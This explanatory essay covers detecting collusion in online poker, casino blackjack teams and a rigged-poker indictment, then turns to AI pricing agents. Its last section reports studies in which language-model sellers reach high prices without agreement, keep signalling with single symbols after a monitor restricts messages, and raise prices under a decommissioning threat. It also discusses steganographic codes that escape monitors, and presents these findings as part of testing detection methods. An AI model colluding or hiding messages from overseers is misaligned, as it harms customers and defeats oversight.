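Players used the internet addresses in the file to look for the person behind the accounts. One address appeared to lead to a house owned by the site's founder, but it was unclear who had used the account, and the company said the founder was not involved. The players later identified a different suspect, an employee at the Costa Rica office. An address may identify a building or a connection, but several people can use either.

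Absolute Poker at first denied that its software had a "super-user account", which can see every player's cards. In October it admitted an internal breach, and it refunded the victims $1.6 million. It had privately promised not to name or sue the cheat in exchange for an explanation of his method.

Absolute Poker was regulated by the Kahnawake Gaming Commission, which licenses gambling sites from a Mohawk territory near Montreal. In January 2008 the commission found that cheating had gone on for about six weeks under seven usernames. Card Player's *Absolute Poker Fined $500,000 for Security Breach* reports that a flaw in the recording of hand histories let an insider see the cards during play, and that he passed this information to others. But HeraldNet describes the commission's finding as a single cheat who used several screen names. If HeraldNet is right, one person was behind all seven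 accounts that looked like partners.

The commission also found that the site had deleted some of its gaming logs, which outsiders need to reconstruct hands. It fined the company $500,000 and ordered two years of random audits.

### UltimateBet

A day after the commission released those findings, managers at UltimateBet, which had the same owner, heard complaints about an account called NioNio. David Paredes had lost $70,000 to it in July 2007. He suspected nothing until he and another player who had lost to it compared notes and analysed their hand histories.

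*Net sleuths spot poker site cheat code* (Goodin, 2008) reports that NioNio had won $300,000 in 3,000 hands and finished ahead in 13 of 14 recorded sessions. The session record alone is weak evidence, because a good player who wins 60 per cent of sessions will win at least 13 out of 14 about once in 120 attempts. The amount won is much more striking. Josem compared it with the results of 870 accounts with at least 2,500 hands each and found that NioNio's win rate was 10 standard deviations above the average, according to a news report reposted by Marcus (2008).

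That comparison probably exaggerates how unusual NioNio was. Luck averages out as more hands are played, so win rates vary less among accounts with many more than 3,000 hands. Suppose the typical account in the comparison had 10,000 hands and all the variation came from luck. NioNio's win rate would then be about 5.5 standard deviations above the average for a player with 3,000 hands. The chance of that is roughly 1 in 50 million, so the account still plainly deserved an investigation.

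UltimateBet acknowledged that it should have flagged these statistics, but said the site's previous owners had classed the accounts as VIPs, which exempted them from normal scrutiny. In February 2008, investigators found unauthorised code in an old auditing system that revealed hole cards during live play, according to the owner's statement in Card Player's *Owner of UltimateBet Confirms Security Breach* (2008).

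The known scheme grew as investigators followed the links between accounts. In May 2008 the owner listed six accounts under 18 names, active from March 2006. The final decision, reported in Card Player's *Kahnawake Issues Final Report on Online Poker Scandal*, listed 23 accounts under 117 names and dated the cheating from June 2003 to December 2007. The cheats averaged five names per account, which split up their winning record, so a customer looking up one name would have found too few hands to prove much. The company could see which names belonged to the same account, so the split records don't excuse it for missing the cheating.

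In September 2008 the Kahnawake Gaming Commission (2008) announced "clear and convincing evidence" that Russell Hamilton, a former world champion, was mainly responsible for the cheating. In its final report, the commission said he was directly associated with most of the computers and internet addresses that the cheating accounts had used. Most of the accounts had also transferred money through his player accounts. His lawyer dismissed the accusations. The commission fined UltimateBet's owner $1.5 million, and the site repaid players more than $22 million. The commission also ordered UltimateBet to preserve all its logs, and gave the police the names of 31 people with varying connections to Hamilton, the accounts or their transactions.

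The win rate had shown that something was wrong, and the code showed how it happened. The devices and transfers connected the accounts to people. They were stronger evidence than a single shared address because they formed a pattern across many accounts and showed where the money went.

Customers might find it harder to investigate this way now. PartyPoker, for example, anonymises the hand histories it gives players, because some people collected them in bulk to build profiles of opponents they had never met. This protects weaker players, but a victim can no longer look up how the same opponent did against others. The company's integrity team is confident that it can catch cheats in other ways.

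### Hidden cards since then

Players still report suspicious accounts. After they alerted GGPoker to an account called Moneytaker69, the site found unusual play and abnormal data from the account's software, according to Card Player. It traced the problem to a weakness in the program on players' computers, fixed it and confiscated $29,795.

In September 2026, a cybersecurity expert exposed attackers who had broken into software that players run alongside their poker programs. The attackers could see victims' screens, including their hole cards. Sofen (2026), in *Third-Party Software Company Impacted By Online Poker Cyber Attack Issues Statement*, reports that there were about 30 known targets, all high-stakes players. One of them, Ignacio Moron, estimated that he lost $60,000 in 15 minutes to an account called Paul Gregg. Richards (2026), in *Superuser Scandal*, reports that two sites had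 already received warnings about that account, and that one had banned it, seized $100,000 and refunded players.

*Online Poker Cheating Scandal May Have Cost Players Up to $4M* (Conneller, 2026) reports that by late October, estimates of the total losses had reached $4 million and Americas Cardroom was refusing refunds. An audit of a poker room's code would not have found this leak, because it was on the victims' computers. A study of the winners' decisions could have found it, because they were acting on knowledge of their opponents' hole cards, as the cheats at UltimateBet had.

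Ordinary partners are much harder to detect this way. They see two extra hole cards instead of everyone's, or none if they only coordinate their raises. One may lose heavily while the other wins. To catch them, a room needs to measure how much each player's actions help or harm every other player.

### The collusion table

Michael Bowling's group at the University of Alberta proposed such a measure in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013). They use "collusion" only for coordinated moves that are individually legal, and call sharing hole cards cheating. They tested their method on this kind of collusion and suggested that it might also detect card sharing.

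The method starts with a value function, a formula or program that estimates how much each player can expect to win from any point in a hand. The function uses the full history of the hand, including everyone's hidden cards, so a poker room can calculate it but a player normally cannot. When a player acts, the estimates change, and the method attributes the change to that player.

Suppose that just before player A raises, A can expect to win 4 chips, B to lose 1 and C to lose 3. After the raise, A can expect to win 3, B to win 2 and C to lose 5. The raise has cost A 1 chip, gained B 3 and cost C 2. Adding up these changes over all of A's actions in the hand gives A's effect on each player. In symbols, the effect of player k on player j is

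C(j, k) = the sum, over k's actions, of V_j(after the action) − V_j(before it),

where V_j is the estimated winnings of player j. Every chip that one player wins comes from another, so the effects of any action add up to zero across the table.

Cards change the estimates too. The method puts these changes in a separate column for chance, which removes much of the luck from the comparison. Mazrooei and colleagues give this example for one hand:

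| Effect on | A's actions | B's actions | C's actions | Chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

The paper gives A's gain from C's actions as +2. This must be a misprint for +1, because C's column has to add up to zero and A's row to −9. The scores below also require +1.

B's actions helped A by 13 chips and A's helped B by 8, while both players' actions hurt C. C still won 30 chips because of lucky cards, so on the results alone A and B look like the victims.

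The total impact score adds up the effects that two players had on themselves and each other. For A and B, this is

−3 + 8 + 13 − 6 = +12.

The marginal impact score asks whether each of them treated the other better than the rest of the table. It takes A's effect on B minus A's average effect on the other opponents, and adds the same difference for B. Here C is the only other opponent, so the score is

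(8 − (−5)) + (13 − (−7)) = 13 + 20 = +33.

A and C score −10 on total impact and −14 on marginal impact, and B and C score −14 and −19. A and B are therefore the suspicious pair on both measures.

With three players, the total impact score always equals what the pair's actions cost the third player, here 5 + 7 = 12. Two strong, honest players whose actions both cost a weak one money will therefore also score highly. The marginal score has the same problem. It equals the total score plus the effects the two players had on each other, here 12 + 8 + 13 = 33. If two honest players each cost C 10 chips and don't affect each other, the total and marginal scores are both +20.

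The two scores respond differently to chip dumping. Suppose A deliberately loses 100 chips to B, and C is unaffected. The total impact score is zero, because A's loss cancels B's gain, so a room using only that score would miss the dumping. The marginal score is +100, because A has helped B and done nothing for C.

### Fourteen artificial players

Mazrooei and colleagues had no suitable collection of human games in which they knew who had colluded, so they created computer players. These played a small form of three-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes, two rounds of betting and only three shared cards. The players learned by counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm that plays a game against itself repeatedly and shifts each strategy towards the actions that would have done better.

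The researchers created colluders by making the algorithm maximise each colluder's own winnings plus 0.9 times its partner's. They did not program them to raise in turn or go easy on each other, and the colluders could not tell each other their cards. This resembles the third form of collusion in Denamganaï's scheme for AI agents, in which a shared reward is enough to produce collusion without a covert signal.

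Mazrooei's thesis describes how she chose 0.9. She tested several weights in matches of a million hands and measured winnings per hand in thousandths of a big blind, a forced bet that one player makes before the betting starts. Averaged over the three possible pairs of seats, the partners' joint gain over two honest players was about 10 thousandths with a weight of 0.5, 59 with 0.9 and 53 with 0.999. The conference paper gives the gain at 0.9 as 53.08, but the thesis reports that figure for a weight of 0.99.

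Only one of the partners gained from the collusion. When the players in the first and third seats colluded at a weight of 0.9, the first player's loss rose from 95 to 299, while the third player's win rose from 276 to 582. The honest player between them lost 283 instead of 182. Someone who looked only at winnings would take the partners for one excellent player and one very bad one.

For the main experiment, the researchers made a strong and a weak version of each of seven types of agent. The weak versions could tell fewer hands apart. The types included two partners that colluded when both were present and otherwise played normally, one that always played normally, one that defended itself whenever it met a colluding pair, and one that always played defensively.

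The last two types were accidental colluders. One always favoured whoever sat on its right, and the other whoever sat on its left. They represented bad players whose odd habits happen to help someone else. They generally lost by it, and the weak agent that favoured its right-hand neighbour lost more than any other agent.

The researchers ran a million-hand match for each of the 364 ways to choose three agents from fourteen. On average, the strong colluders won about 36 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 32 for the strong normal player. The gap is small because each colluder met its partner in only 12 of its 78 matches. The weak colluders lost about 12 thousandths per hand, compared with 15 for the weak normal player. Ranking the agents by winnings would therefore have missed the weak pair and barely separated the strong pair from honest experts.

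### How well the scores worked

The researchers calculated both scores for all 91 pairs of agents, using two value functions. Version A assumed that everyone would play the rest of the hand like the strong normal agent. Version B used a strategy of middling quality that none of the fourteen agents played. The scores, again in thousandths of a big blind per hand, were:

| Pair | Total, A | Total, B | Marginal, A | Marginal, B |
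|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong colluders | 100.6 | 89.0 | 109.2 | 110.7 |
| Weak colluders | 38.6 | 30.6 | 45.4 | 41.7 |
| Strong and weak agents favouring the right | 37.5 | 34.8 | 119.6 | 123.8 |
| Strong agents favouring the left and right | 34.9 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 35.3 |
| Highest of the other 87 pairs | 9.2 | 13.3 | 5.4 | 14.0 |

Both colluding pairs ranked in the top four every time, and accidental colluders always took the other two places. This is a good result, especially since the weak colluders were losing money. But the margin of error was about 15 either way, so the exact order often means little. In version A, for example, the weak colluders ranked second on total impact but were not clearly ahead of third or fourth place.

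The marginal score ranked two accidental colluders above the strong deliberate ones in both versions. These agents did not intend to help each other. One favoured the player in the next seat, and the method measured only the effect of that play, not the intent behind it.

A human investigator could look at what happened when someone else took the suspected partner's seat. A player with a bad habit should treat the newcomer the same way, while a colluder should stop helping. This would be a useful second test for a poker room, because online players change tables often and the records include where everyone sat.

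Mazrooei and colleagues also repeated version B with 100,000 hands per combination, a tenth as many as before. The strong colluders came first on both scores, and the weak ones came fourth on total impact and third on marginal impact. But with less data, the margin of error should be about three times as wide, roughly 47 either way. The weak colluders scored only about 30 on each measure, so another run might well have missed them.

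This is also a lot of data for a poker room. Each pair's score combined 12 combinations, so even the smaller test used 1.2 million hands per pair. The researchers note that professionals often play more than 400,000 hands a year online. At that rate, a professional would need three years to play enough hands, all with the partner at the table. In bridge, EDGAR works with hundreds or thousands of deals, because its detectors look for particular decisions that honest players rarely get right so often.

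### Screening and its limits

The scores rank pairs and do not estimate the probability that any of them colluded. Mazrooei and colleagues describe the method as a way for investigators to decide whom to examine first. A room with 10,000 players has nearly 50 million possible pairs, and some will rank at the top even if everyone is honest. If collusion is rare, many of the highest-scoring pairs may be innocent, as with the bridge pairs that EDGAR screens.

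A poor value function can also attribute a loss to the wrong player. A simple one tested in the thesis assumes that everyone will call for the rest of the hand. Suppose that A raises with a weak hand to drive out C, who has a middling one. If C were certain to call, the raise would benefit C, because A would be betting more money on the worse hand. When C folds instead, the function counts the lost pot as C's own mistake. A better value function would factor in that C is likely to fold to the raise, and attribute the loss to A.

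Both versions in the main experiment worked without knowledge of the colluding strategies, so the value function need not be perfect. But the same algorithm had produced both the value functions and the players, and the game was much simpler than those people usually play for money. Estimating what a position is worth is harder in no-limit poker, where players can choose the size of their bets and a table may seat nine. Human players also get tired, angry or bored. An error in the estimates could make two players with the same unusual style look like partners.

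The experiment also tested only colluders who cooperated on every hand they played together. At a weight of 0.5, the thesis's colluders gained about 10 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which is less than the main experiment's margin of error, so the method would probably have missed them even after a million hands per combination. Partners could also limit their help to the largest pots, or rotate among a group so that no two of them play together often. None of the artificial players shared hole cards or belonged to a group of more than two.

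Poker rooms could run the kind of blind test that Sarah Bell suggested for bridge, using players they have already banned and similar customers under no suspicion. They would have to choose players whose bans rested on messages, money transfers or confessions. If they used players banned for suspicious betting, the test would mainly show whether the new method agreed with the old one.

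## Casino surveillance: blackjack teams and rigged poker tables

A casino watching for blackjack teams can see every card a counter uses, but it has a harder time finding out which customers are partners.

### How a counting team divides the work

Many card counters use a system called Hi-Lo. They add one for every card from 2 to 6 that leaves the shoe, subtract one for every ten, jack, queen, king or ace, and ignore the rest. Dividing the total by the number of decks left gives the true count, so a total of +9 with three decks left is a true count of +3. As a rule of thumb, the player starts about half a per cent behind the casino and gains half a per cent with each point of the true count. At +3, the player is about one per cent ahead.

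A card-counting team splits the job so that neither member's bets change much. The spotter counts and bets the minimum on every hand. When the count is high enough, the spotter signals to a partner, the big player, who sits down, bets heavily until the count drops, and then leaves.

Al Francesco, a professional gambler, ran teams like this in the early 1970s. Groups of students and graduates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made the method famous from about 1980. Investors funded them, and recruits had to pass tests. In *Bringing Down the House*, Ben Mezrich's partly fictionalised account of one MIT team, a spotter folds their arms to call the big player over, then gives them the count by using a code word in a casual remark. "Sweet" means +16, as in sweet sixteen. The big player needs the count because they missed the earlier cards and must continue counting themselves.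 Researchers have since given similar roles to language models.

A casino would need a long time to detect the team from its winnings. A big player who bets $1,000 a hand with a one per cent advantage expects to make $10 a hand, but the standard deviation of each hand is about $1,150. After 100 hands the expected profit is $1,000 and the standard deviation is about $11,500, so the big player will be behind nearly half the time. The expected profit reaches two standard deviations only after about 53,000 hands.

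### Recounting the shoe

Video lets the casino check much sooner. A reviewer rewinds to the last shuffle, counts the cards as a spotter would, and notes the count whenever somebody bets, joins or leaves. A lone counter raises and lowers bets with the count, but a big player bets large throughout, so the reviewer checks instead whether the big player arrives when the count is high and leaves when it falls.

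The reviewer can then check who was already sitting at the table each time the big player arrived. If it was usually the same low-stakes customer, that person may be the spotter, and the reviewer can look at what they did just before the big player came over. The reviewer should also check how often the customer made the same gesture when the count was low, since people fold their arms for many reasons.

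As an illustration, suppose that a shoe is favourable 15 per cent of the time. A player joins 12 shoes partway through, without having seen the earlier cards, and at least ten of them are favourable. If the player's arrivals had nothing to do with the count, the chance of exactly k favourable shoes would be

C(12, k) × 0.15^k × 0.85^(12 − k),

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k shoes from 12. Adding the chances for 10, 11 and 12 gives 2.8 × 10^−7, or about one in 3.5 million.

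This player almost certainly had information about the shoe, but the calculation cannot show how they got it. A spotter may have signalled to them, they may have counted unnoticed from behind the table, or a dishonest dealer may have passed on the count.

The figure also depends on the 15 per cent rate. High true counts are more common late in the shoe, so a player who tends to join late will find more favourable shoes by luck. If the right rate for such a player is 25 per cent, the figure rises to about one in 27,000. A reviewer should take the rate from other customers who joined at a similar stage of the shoe.

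How the investigator chose the evidence can matter much more. Checking many players has a limited effect here. If the casino reviews 10,000 honest customers with 12 arrivals each, the chance that any of them joins at least ten favourable shoes is still only about one in 350. Leaving out arrivals distorts the result far more. Suppose the player joined 40 shoes, ten of them favourable, and the reviewer saved only 12 clips, including all ten favourable ones. An honest player would join at least ten favourable shoes in 40 about one time in 15, but the file would look exactly like the one-in-3.5-million case. The reviewer can prevent this by deciding in advance to count every arrival over, say, the next two weekends.

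### Watchlists and relationship matching

Casinos also exchange information about players. Many casinos subscribed to Griffin Investigations, a detective agency that circulated photographs and descriptions of suspected cheats and card counters. Its investigators reportedly noticed that many young counters had addresses near Boston, and used MIT yearbooks to identify them. A team could replace a player whom casinos recognised, but a replacement from the same campus could still be linked to the team.

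Jeff Jonas, a software developer in Las Vegas, automated the search for such connections. His company, which IBM bought in 2005, built a program for casinos called NORA (Non-Obvious Relationship Awareness). NORA first matches records that belong to the same person, even if one has a misspelled name or a birth date with two digits swapped. It then links different people through details they share.

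For example, a big player might check into the hotel with the same telephone number that a spotter put on a loyalty card application two years earlier. Neither record looks suspicious alone, and the two people may never have spoken at a table. The same search can cover employees, which matters because a dealer can help a player in ways that a spotter cannot.

As with linked accounts in online poker, the value of a match depends on how many innocent people share the same detail. Few strangers share a private telephone number, but a dormitory with 300 residents contains 44,850 possible pairs, and hardly any of them will be blackjack partners. Following links through friends of friends makes the problem worse. If everyone has 50 recorded connections, two steps from one suspect can reach up to 2,500 people. Matching can also miss a player who pays cash and gives a false name, since that player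 may leave no details to match.

A match and a recount are stronger evidence together, because the recount suggests that somebody informed the big player and the match suggests who it might have been.

### A table full of partners

In October 2025, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn announced charges against 31 people over poker games in which the cheats allegedly had access to hidden cards, unlike card counters, who use cards that everybody at the table can see. The indictment, *United States of America against Ernest Aiello* (U.S. District Court, Eastern District of New York, 2025), concerns illegal games in New York, Las Vegas, Miami and elsewhere from 2019 onwards. The defendants included Chauncey Billups, then head coach of the Portland Trail Blazers basketball team, and Damon Jones, a former player, along with alleged members of Mafia families. Prosecutors say Billups and Jones were "Face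 Cards", celebrities whose presence attracted wealthy victims.

*31 Defendants, Including Members and Associates of Organized Crime Families*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, describes an alleged scheme in which an altered shuffling machine read every card in the deck. Because the dealer gave out the cards in a fixed order, the machine could calculate who would have the winning hand. It sent this information to an off-site operator, who passed it by mobile phone to a player at the table known as the "Quarterback" or "Driver". That player then signalled to the rest of the team.

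In a letter asking a judge to keep defendants in custody, prosecutors said that the Quarterback touched a chip of a certain colour or tapped their chin, wrist or arm, and that the team had a signal for each of its players (Elassar, *Barcoded decks, contact lenses and X-ray tables*). One tap could therefore identify the teammate with the best hand. The others would know to fold, or to raise and draw more money from the victim.

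Prosecutors also describe a chip tray with hidden cameras, an X-ray table that could read face-down cards, and marked cards that could be read through special contact lenses. Sal Piacente, a casino consultant, told Elassar that ordinary shuffling machines already contain a camera to check that no card is missing, and the cheats used that camera for another purpose.

According to the indictment, everyone at the table except the victims was on the cheating team. An ordinary casino has its own reasons to stop a team from cheating its customers, but the organisers of these games were allegedly on the team. A gambling expert in Fox Business' *NBA gambling probe reveals 'Wild West' of private card games* contrasted casinos, which have extensive surveillance, with private games, where players rely entirely on whoever runs the game. Victims allegedly lost at least $7.15 million, including about $1.8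 million lost by one victim in June and July 2023.

### Messages, photographs and payments

Investigators from Homeland Security and New York's Waterfront Commission uncovered the scheme more than four years before the arrests. Ricky Patel, who led Homeland Security Investigations in New York, said at the press conference that agents had studied communications and traced the money. He does not say in Rev's transcript, *FBI Briefing on NBA Gambling Investigation*, what first drew their attention to the games.

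Much of the evidence made public so far came from the defendants' phones and online accounts. CBS News' *How NBA figures and mafia families allegedly stole millions* reproduces a photograph from a defendant's iCloud account that shows a dismantled shuffling machine. AppleInsider's *How iCloud backups helped expose a mob and NBA linked poker cheating* reports that the iCloud data also included images of an X-ray table and a computer program that tracked information from the altered machines.

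Members of the team also texted each other about the cheating while they played. To Vima's *The Rigged Poker Games That Used NBA Stars and James Bond Tech* reports that at a 2019 game in Las Vegas, one defendant suggested that Billups lose a hand on purpose to avoid suspicion. Another replied that this was unnecessary because the victim was too star-struck to notice. Deliberate losses would make a statistical test of the team's results less sensitive, but would not hide the text messages proposing them.

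In February 2026, a federal appeals court denied pretrial release to a defendant accused of extortion. Its order, *United States v. Aiello (Gelardo)* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, 2026), refers to "weighty evidence (including incriminating text messages)", but the court was not deciding whether he was guilty.

Jones pleaded guilty in April 2026 and admitted attracting victims to rigged games and belonging to cheating teams, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former National Basketball Association Player and Coach Damon Jones Pleads Guilty* (2026). His admission is strong evidence that such teams existed, but it does not show what each of the other defendants knew.

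That question is central to the case against Billups, who denies the charges. Mitchell Epner, a former federal prosecutor, said in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Experts say criminal intent will be key in prosecuting NBA's Billups* (2025) that prosecutors must prove Billups knew the games were fixed and profited from being there. Epner said that accepting money to bring rich players to a game is not illegal in itself. Court filings cited by To Vima say that Billups received $50,000 after a rigged game in October 2020. That payment would be consistent with his knowing about the cheating or with his only being paid to attract players. The text suggesting that he lose a hand is more incriminating, but its value as evidence depends on whether anybody passed the suggestion to him and what else they told him.

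Six of the 31 defendants had pleaded guilty by 12 June 2026 (DeStefano, *Prosecutors in sprawling mob gambling case*, 2026). A Missouri gambler charged in both this case and a related sports-betting case admitted guilt in October (Law360, *NBA Bettor Pleads Out, Rozier And Pal Seek Separate Trials*). The court has moved the trial of Billups and several others to March 2027 (Law360, *Ex-NBA Coach's Rigged Poker Game Trial Pushed To 2027*). The charges against those who have not pleaded guilty remain allegations.

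### How much a player's manner reveals

Surveillance staff also look for behavioural tells, such as nervousness or glances between supposed strangers. There is little published evidence on how often this identifies cheats or implicates honest customers, and research on related tasks gives reason for caution.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of experiments in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell lies from truths. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They labelled 47 per cent of lies as lies, but also 39 per cent of true statements, so they were only about 1.2 times as likely to call a lie a lie as to call a true statement one. If one casino customer in 1,000 belonged to a team, and surveillance staff were no better than these judges, a customer they found shifty would have only about a 1.2 in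 1,000 chance of belonging to one. Staff who know a casino well may do better, but their accuracy would need to be measured.

Poker players' arm movements may reveal a little about their cards. In 2013, Michael Slepian and colleagues published experiments in which people watched short clips of professionals placing bets and judged how good their cards were. Viewers did slightly better than chance when they saw only the players' arms, worse than chance when they saw only their faces, and no better than chance when they saw the whole upper body. The players were trying to conceal their cards, so the experiments don't show whether a viewer could spot a prearranged signal such as a tap on the wrist.

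A player's decisions can look suspicious even without any suspicious gestures. After the arrests, the poker professional Matt Berkey said that friends who had played in an allegedly rigged game described opponents who were terrible but kept winning, according to Larry Brown Sports. Cheaters who know who will win can ignore the normal odds, so their play would look bad even as they won. Yet some of the friends were not fully convinced that the game was rigged and kept going back. Bad players sometimes have lucky runs, and without a record of everyone's cards, the friends could not check whether the bad decisions were too well timed to be luck.

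### Exclusion and prosecution

Counting cards in one's head is legal in the United States, alone or in a team, but Nevada makes it a crime to use a device to help with the count. A casino that spots a counter can shuffle early or limit the player's bets, and in Nevada it can usually ask the player to leave. In New Jersey, however, the state Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that a casino could not exclude Ken Uston, who had been a big player for Francesco, merely for counting cards, because the state's gaming commission had made no rule allowing such exclusions.

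The alleged poker teams, by contrast, tampered with equipment to learn hidden cards and persuaded victims to bet in a game they believed was fair. *Will this 'thing' Ever Really Come to an End?* (Savona and Lo Giudice, 2026) reports that the indictment charges 29 of the 31 defendants with conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries a sentence of up to 20 years.

How sure an overseer needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let L be the cost of acting against an honest player, G the cost of leaving a real counter alone, and p the probability that the player is a counter. On average, acting costs less than waiting if

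p > L / (L + G).

Suppose a casino would lose $2,000 in future business by excluding an honest customer and $8,000 by letting a team continue. It should exclude a player once the probability that the player is on a team passes 20 per cent. Convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. If a court regarded it as 99 times as bad, the threshold for conviction would be 99 per cent.

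The number of well-timed arrivals a casino needs to see depends on how certain it has to be. Suppose that one high-stakes player in 1,000 works with a spotter, and that these players arrive when the shoe is favourable 90 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent for everyone else. Each favourable arrival then multiplies the odds that a player has a spotter by 0.90/0.15, or 6. After three in a row, the probability is about 18 per cent. After four it is 56 per cent, which is enough for the casino to exclude the player. It takes seven in a row to pass 99 per cent.

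A big player who acts on a spotter's count commits no crime, so even 70 well-timed arrivals would not justify a prosecution. Prosecutors would need evidence of something else, such as a hidden device or a colluding dealer.

A casino may also set its threshold too low, because some of the harm from its mistakes falls on customers. An honest customer who is wrongly flagged loses the right to play, and other casinos may receive their photograph. Calling someone a cheat is more serious still. Griffin Investigations filed for bankruptcy protection in 2005 after two professional gamblers, James Grosjean and Michael Russo, won a defamation case against it.

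## A simulated market: does the partner react to the exact wording?

Sellers earn more if they all keep their prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the others. Human sellers usually need some kind of agreement to avoid undercutting. AI pricing agents can reach high prices without an agreement, and if they can write to each other, they can also agree openly or through a hidden code. In October 2026, Denamganaï proposed a test called Partner-Outsider Positive Listening for codes hidden in ordinary remarks. An overseer rewords a message without changing its meaning, then checks whether the rewording changes how the suspected partner acts but not how an uninvolved agent acts.

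### High prices without a code

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two agents set prices for competing firms 300 times in each run. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and it could not send messages.

Under the paper's demand formula, two competing firms whose product costs $1 to make would each charge about $1.47. A single owner of both firms would charge about $1.92 and earn roughly 50 per cent more. In 42 runs with GPT-4, the agents generally charged more than the competitive price. Half the runs used instructions that stressed profit, and the other half used instructions noting that a lower price usually sells more. The instructions that stressed profit led to higher prices and to profits close to a single owner's. Neither version suggests collusion,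 so an overseer who read the instructions would have found nothing wrong. The paper's August 2026 revision reports that the results also hold for a newer model, GPT-5.2.

The agents wrote plans for their own later use, and some of these warned against starting a price war. When Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plan with one of these warnings, the agent set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to follow a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which makes undercutting less attractive. Neither agent had agreed to anything, so this is not secret cooperation, but customers still pay the higher price.

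*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studied sellers who could message one another. In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices (asks), and a trade happens when a bid meets an ask. Five buyers valued each lot of metal at $100 and five sellers valued it at $80, so the competitive price was $90. When sellers could exchange messages, they coordinated more and set higher asks, and the average trade price was $90.52, compared with $87.71 without messages.

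But their total profit was lower, at about $451 compared with $613, though the margins of error overlap widely. Dividing each total by its average profit per lot suggests that they sold about 43 lots instead of 79. An overseer who looked only for unusual profits could have missed them, as with the weak colluders in the poker experiment.

In some sessions, Agrawal and colleagues warned the sellers that a regulator was monitoring their messages. If an overseer agent found blatant collusion, it limited all later messages to five characters. The sellers coordinated less and the average price fell to $86.24, but some kept trying with single symbols, such as a downward arrow, apparently to propose lower asks. In other sessions, the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission agents that did not keep up their profit margins. The average price then rose to about $96, whether or not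 anyone was monitoring the messages.

### The limit on reading messages

Steganography is hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) calls a steganographic system perfectly secure if its coded texts have exactly the same probability distribution as innocent ones. Wang and Moulin point out in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that no statistical test can then reliably detect the hidden message.

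The likelihood ratio for any conversation is then 1, so a more capable monitor or a longer record does not help.

Many codes fall short of this. Denamganaï gives a limit for a monitor that sees one coded message and one innocent message and has to pick the coded one. Its chance of being right is at most

1/2 + √(ε/2),

where ε is the relative entropy, a measure of how far the two distributions differ. If ε is 0.02, the monitor can be right at most 60 per cent of the time. If ε is 0.0002, the limit is 51 per cent. Small differences add up over many messages, so a long record may still expose an imperfect code.

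The limit does not apply to an overseer who can also replay the partner's decisions.

### Rewording the message

The overseer picks a logged turn in which the suspected partner received the speaker's message before setting a price. Another model rewords the message without changing its meaning. The overseer then gives the recorded prompt to several fresh copies of the partner's model, some with the original message and some with the reworded one, and compares the prices they choose.

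If the partner is following a code in the wording, the change should affect the partner's price. But language models can also react to wording for innocent reasons. The overseer therefore repeats the experiment with an outsider, another copy of the same model. The outsider receives the same role and public history, but not the partner's private instructions, messages or notes.

The outsider plays a role similar to that of players at other tables in duplicate bridge, although Denamganaï does not make this comparison. Those players hold the same cards in the same seat as a suspect, so their choices help to show whether the suspect's lead was odd. The outsider similarly shows how an uninvolved agent would act in the partner's position. But the outsider reads the same message as the suspect, while players at other tables never hear the suspect's partner cough.

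The test also compares how much rewording changes each listener's behaviour, instead of comparing their decisions directly. In Denamganaï's market, the outsider chose a price above the partner's previous price in 89 per cent of its replies to the original messages, so the two listeners' decisions would have looked different even without rewording. The overseer doesn't need to know which price was best, whereas an investigator looking for bridge decisions that are too good for the permitted information has to know what a good decision would have been.

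To measure a change in behaviour, Denamganaï uses the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities, p and q:

TV(p, q) = ½ × the sum, over every action a, of |p(a) − q(a)|.

The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two sets have no action in common. It is also the smallest share of replies that would have to change to turn one set into the other. A listener's reaction to wording is the average distance over the tested turns:

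PL(listener) = average of TV(actions after the original, actions after the rewording).

The result of the test is the gap between the two listeners:

gap = PL(partner) − PL(outsider).

In this made-up example, each listener replies five times to each version on a single turn and can lower, hold or raise its price.

| Version of the message | Partner: lower / hold / raise | Outsider: lower / hold / raise |
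|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 2 / 3 |
| Original again | 5 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 4 |
| Reworded | 1 / 3 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 4 |

After the rewording, the partner's share of "lower" replies falls from 0.8 to 0.2, "hold" rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and "raise" rises from 0 to 0.2. The distance is ½ × (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.6. For the outsider it is ½ × (0 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, so the gap between the two distances is 0.4.

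The second row is needed because replies vary by chance. A listener choosing between two prices by coin toss would show an average distance of about 0.25 between two batches of five replies, even if the message stayed the same. Denamganaï therefore subtracts the distance between the two unchanged batches. In the example this is 0.2 for both listeners, so the corrected distances are 0.4 for the partner and 0 for the outsider, and the gap is still 0.4. If one listener's replies varied more by chance than the other's, the correction would change the gap.

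### Three sellers and a script

Denamganaï used Agrawal and colleagues' auction software with three sellers and three buyers. Each market lasted ten simulated hours. Each seller could send one message an hour, which the other sellers read at the start of the next hour. All the traders ran on one model, DeepSeek v4-flash, but a script wrote the messages of the seller suspected of sending signals. The script chose among eight short remarks about the market, each with two versions that had the same meaning but differed in a feature of their wording.

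There were five conditions, with ten markets in each:

- no collusion;
- a joint reward, in which the speaker and partner had private instructions saying that their bonus depended on their combined profit, but the messages were neutral;
- a joint reward and a stated intention, in which the speaker also said openly what it would do with its price;
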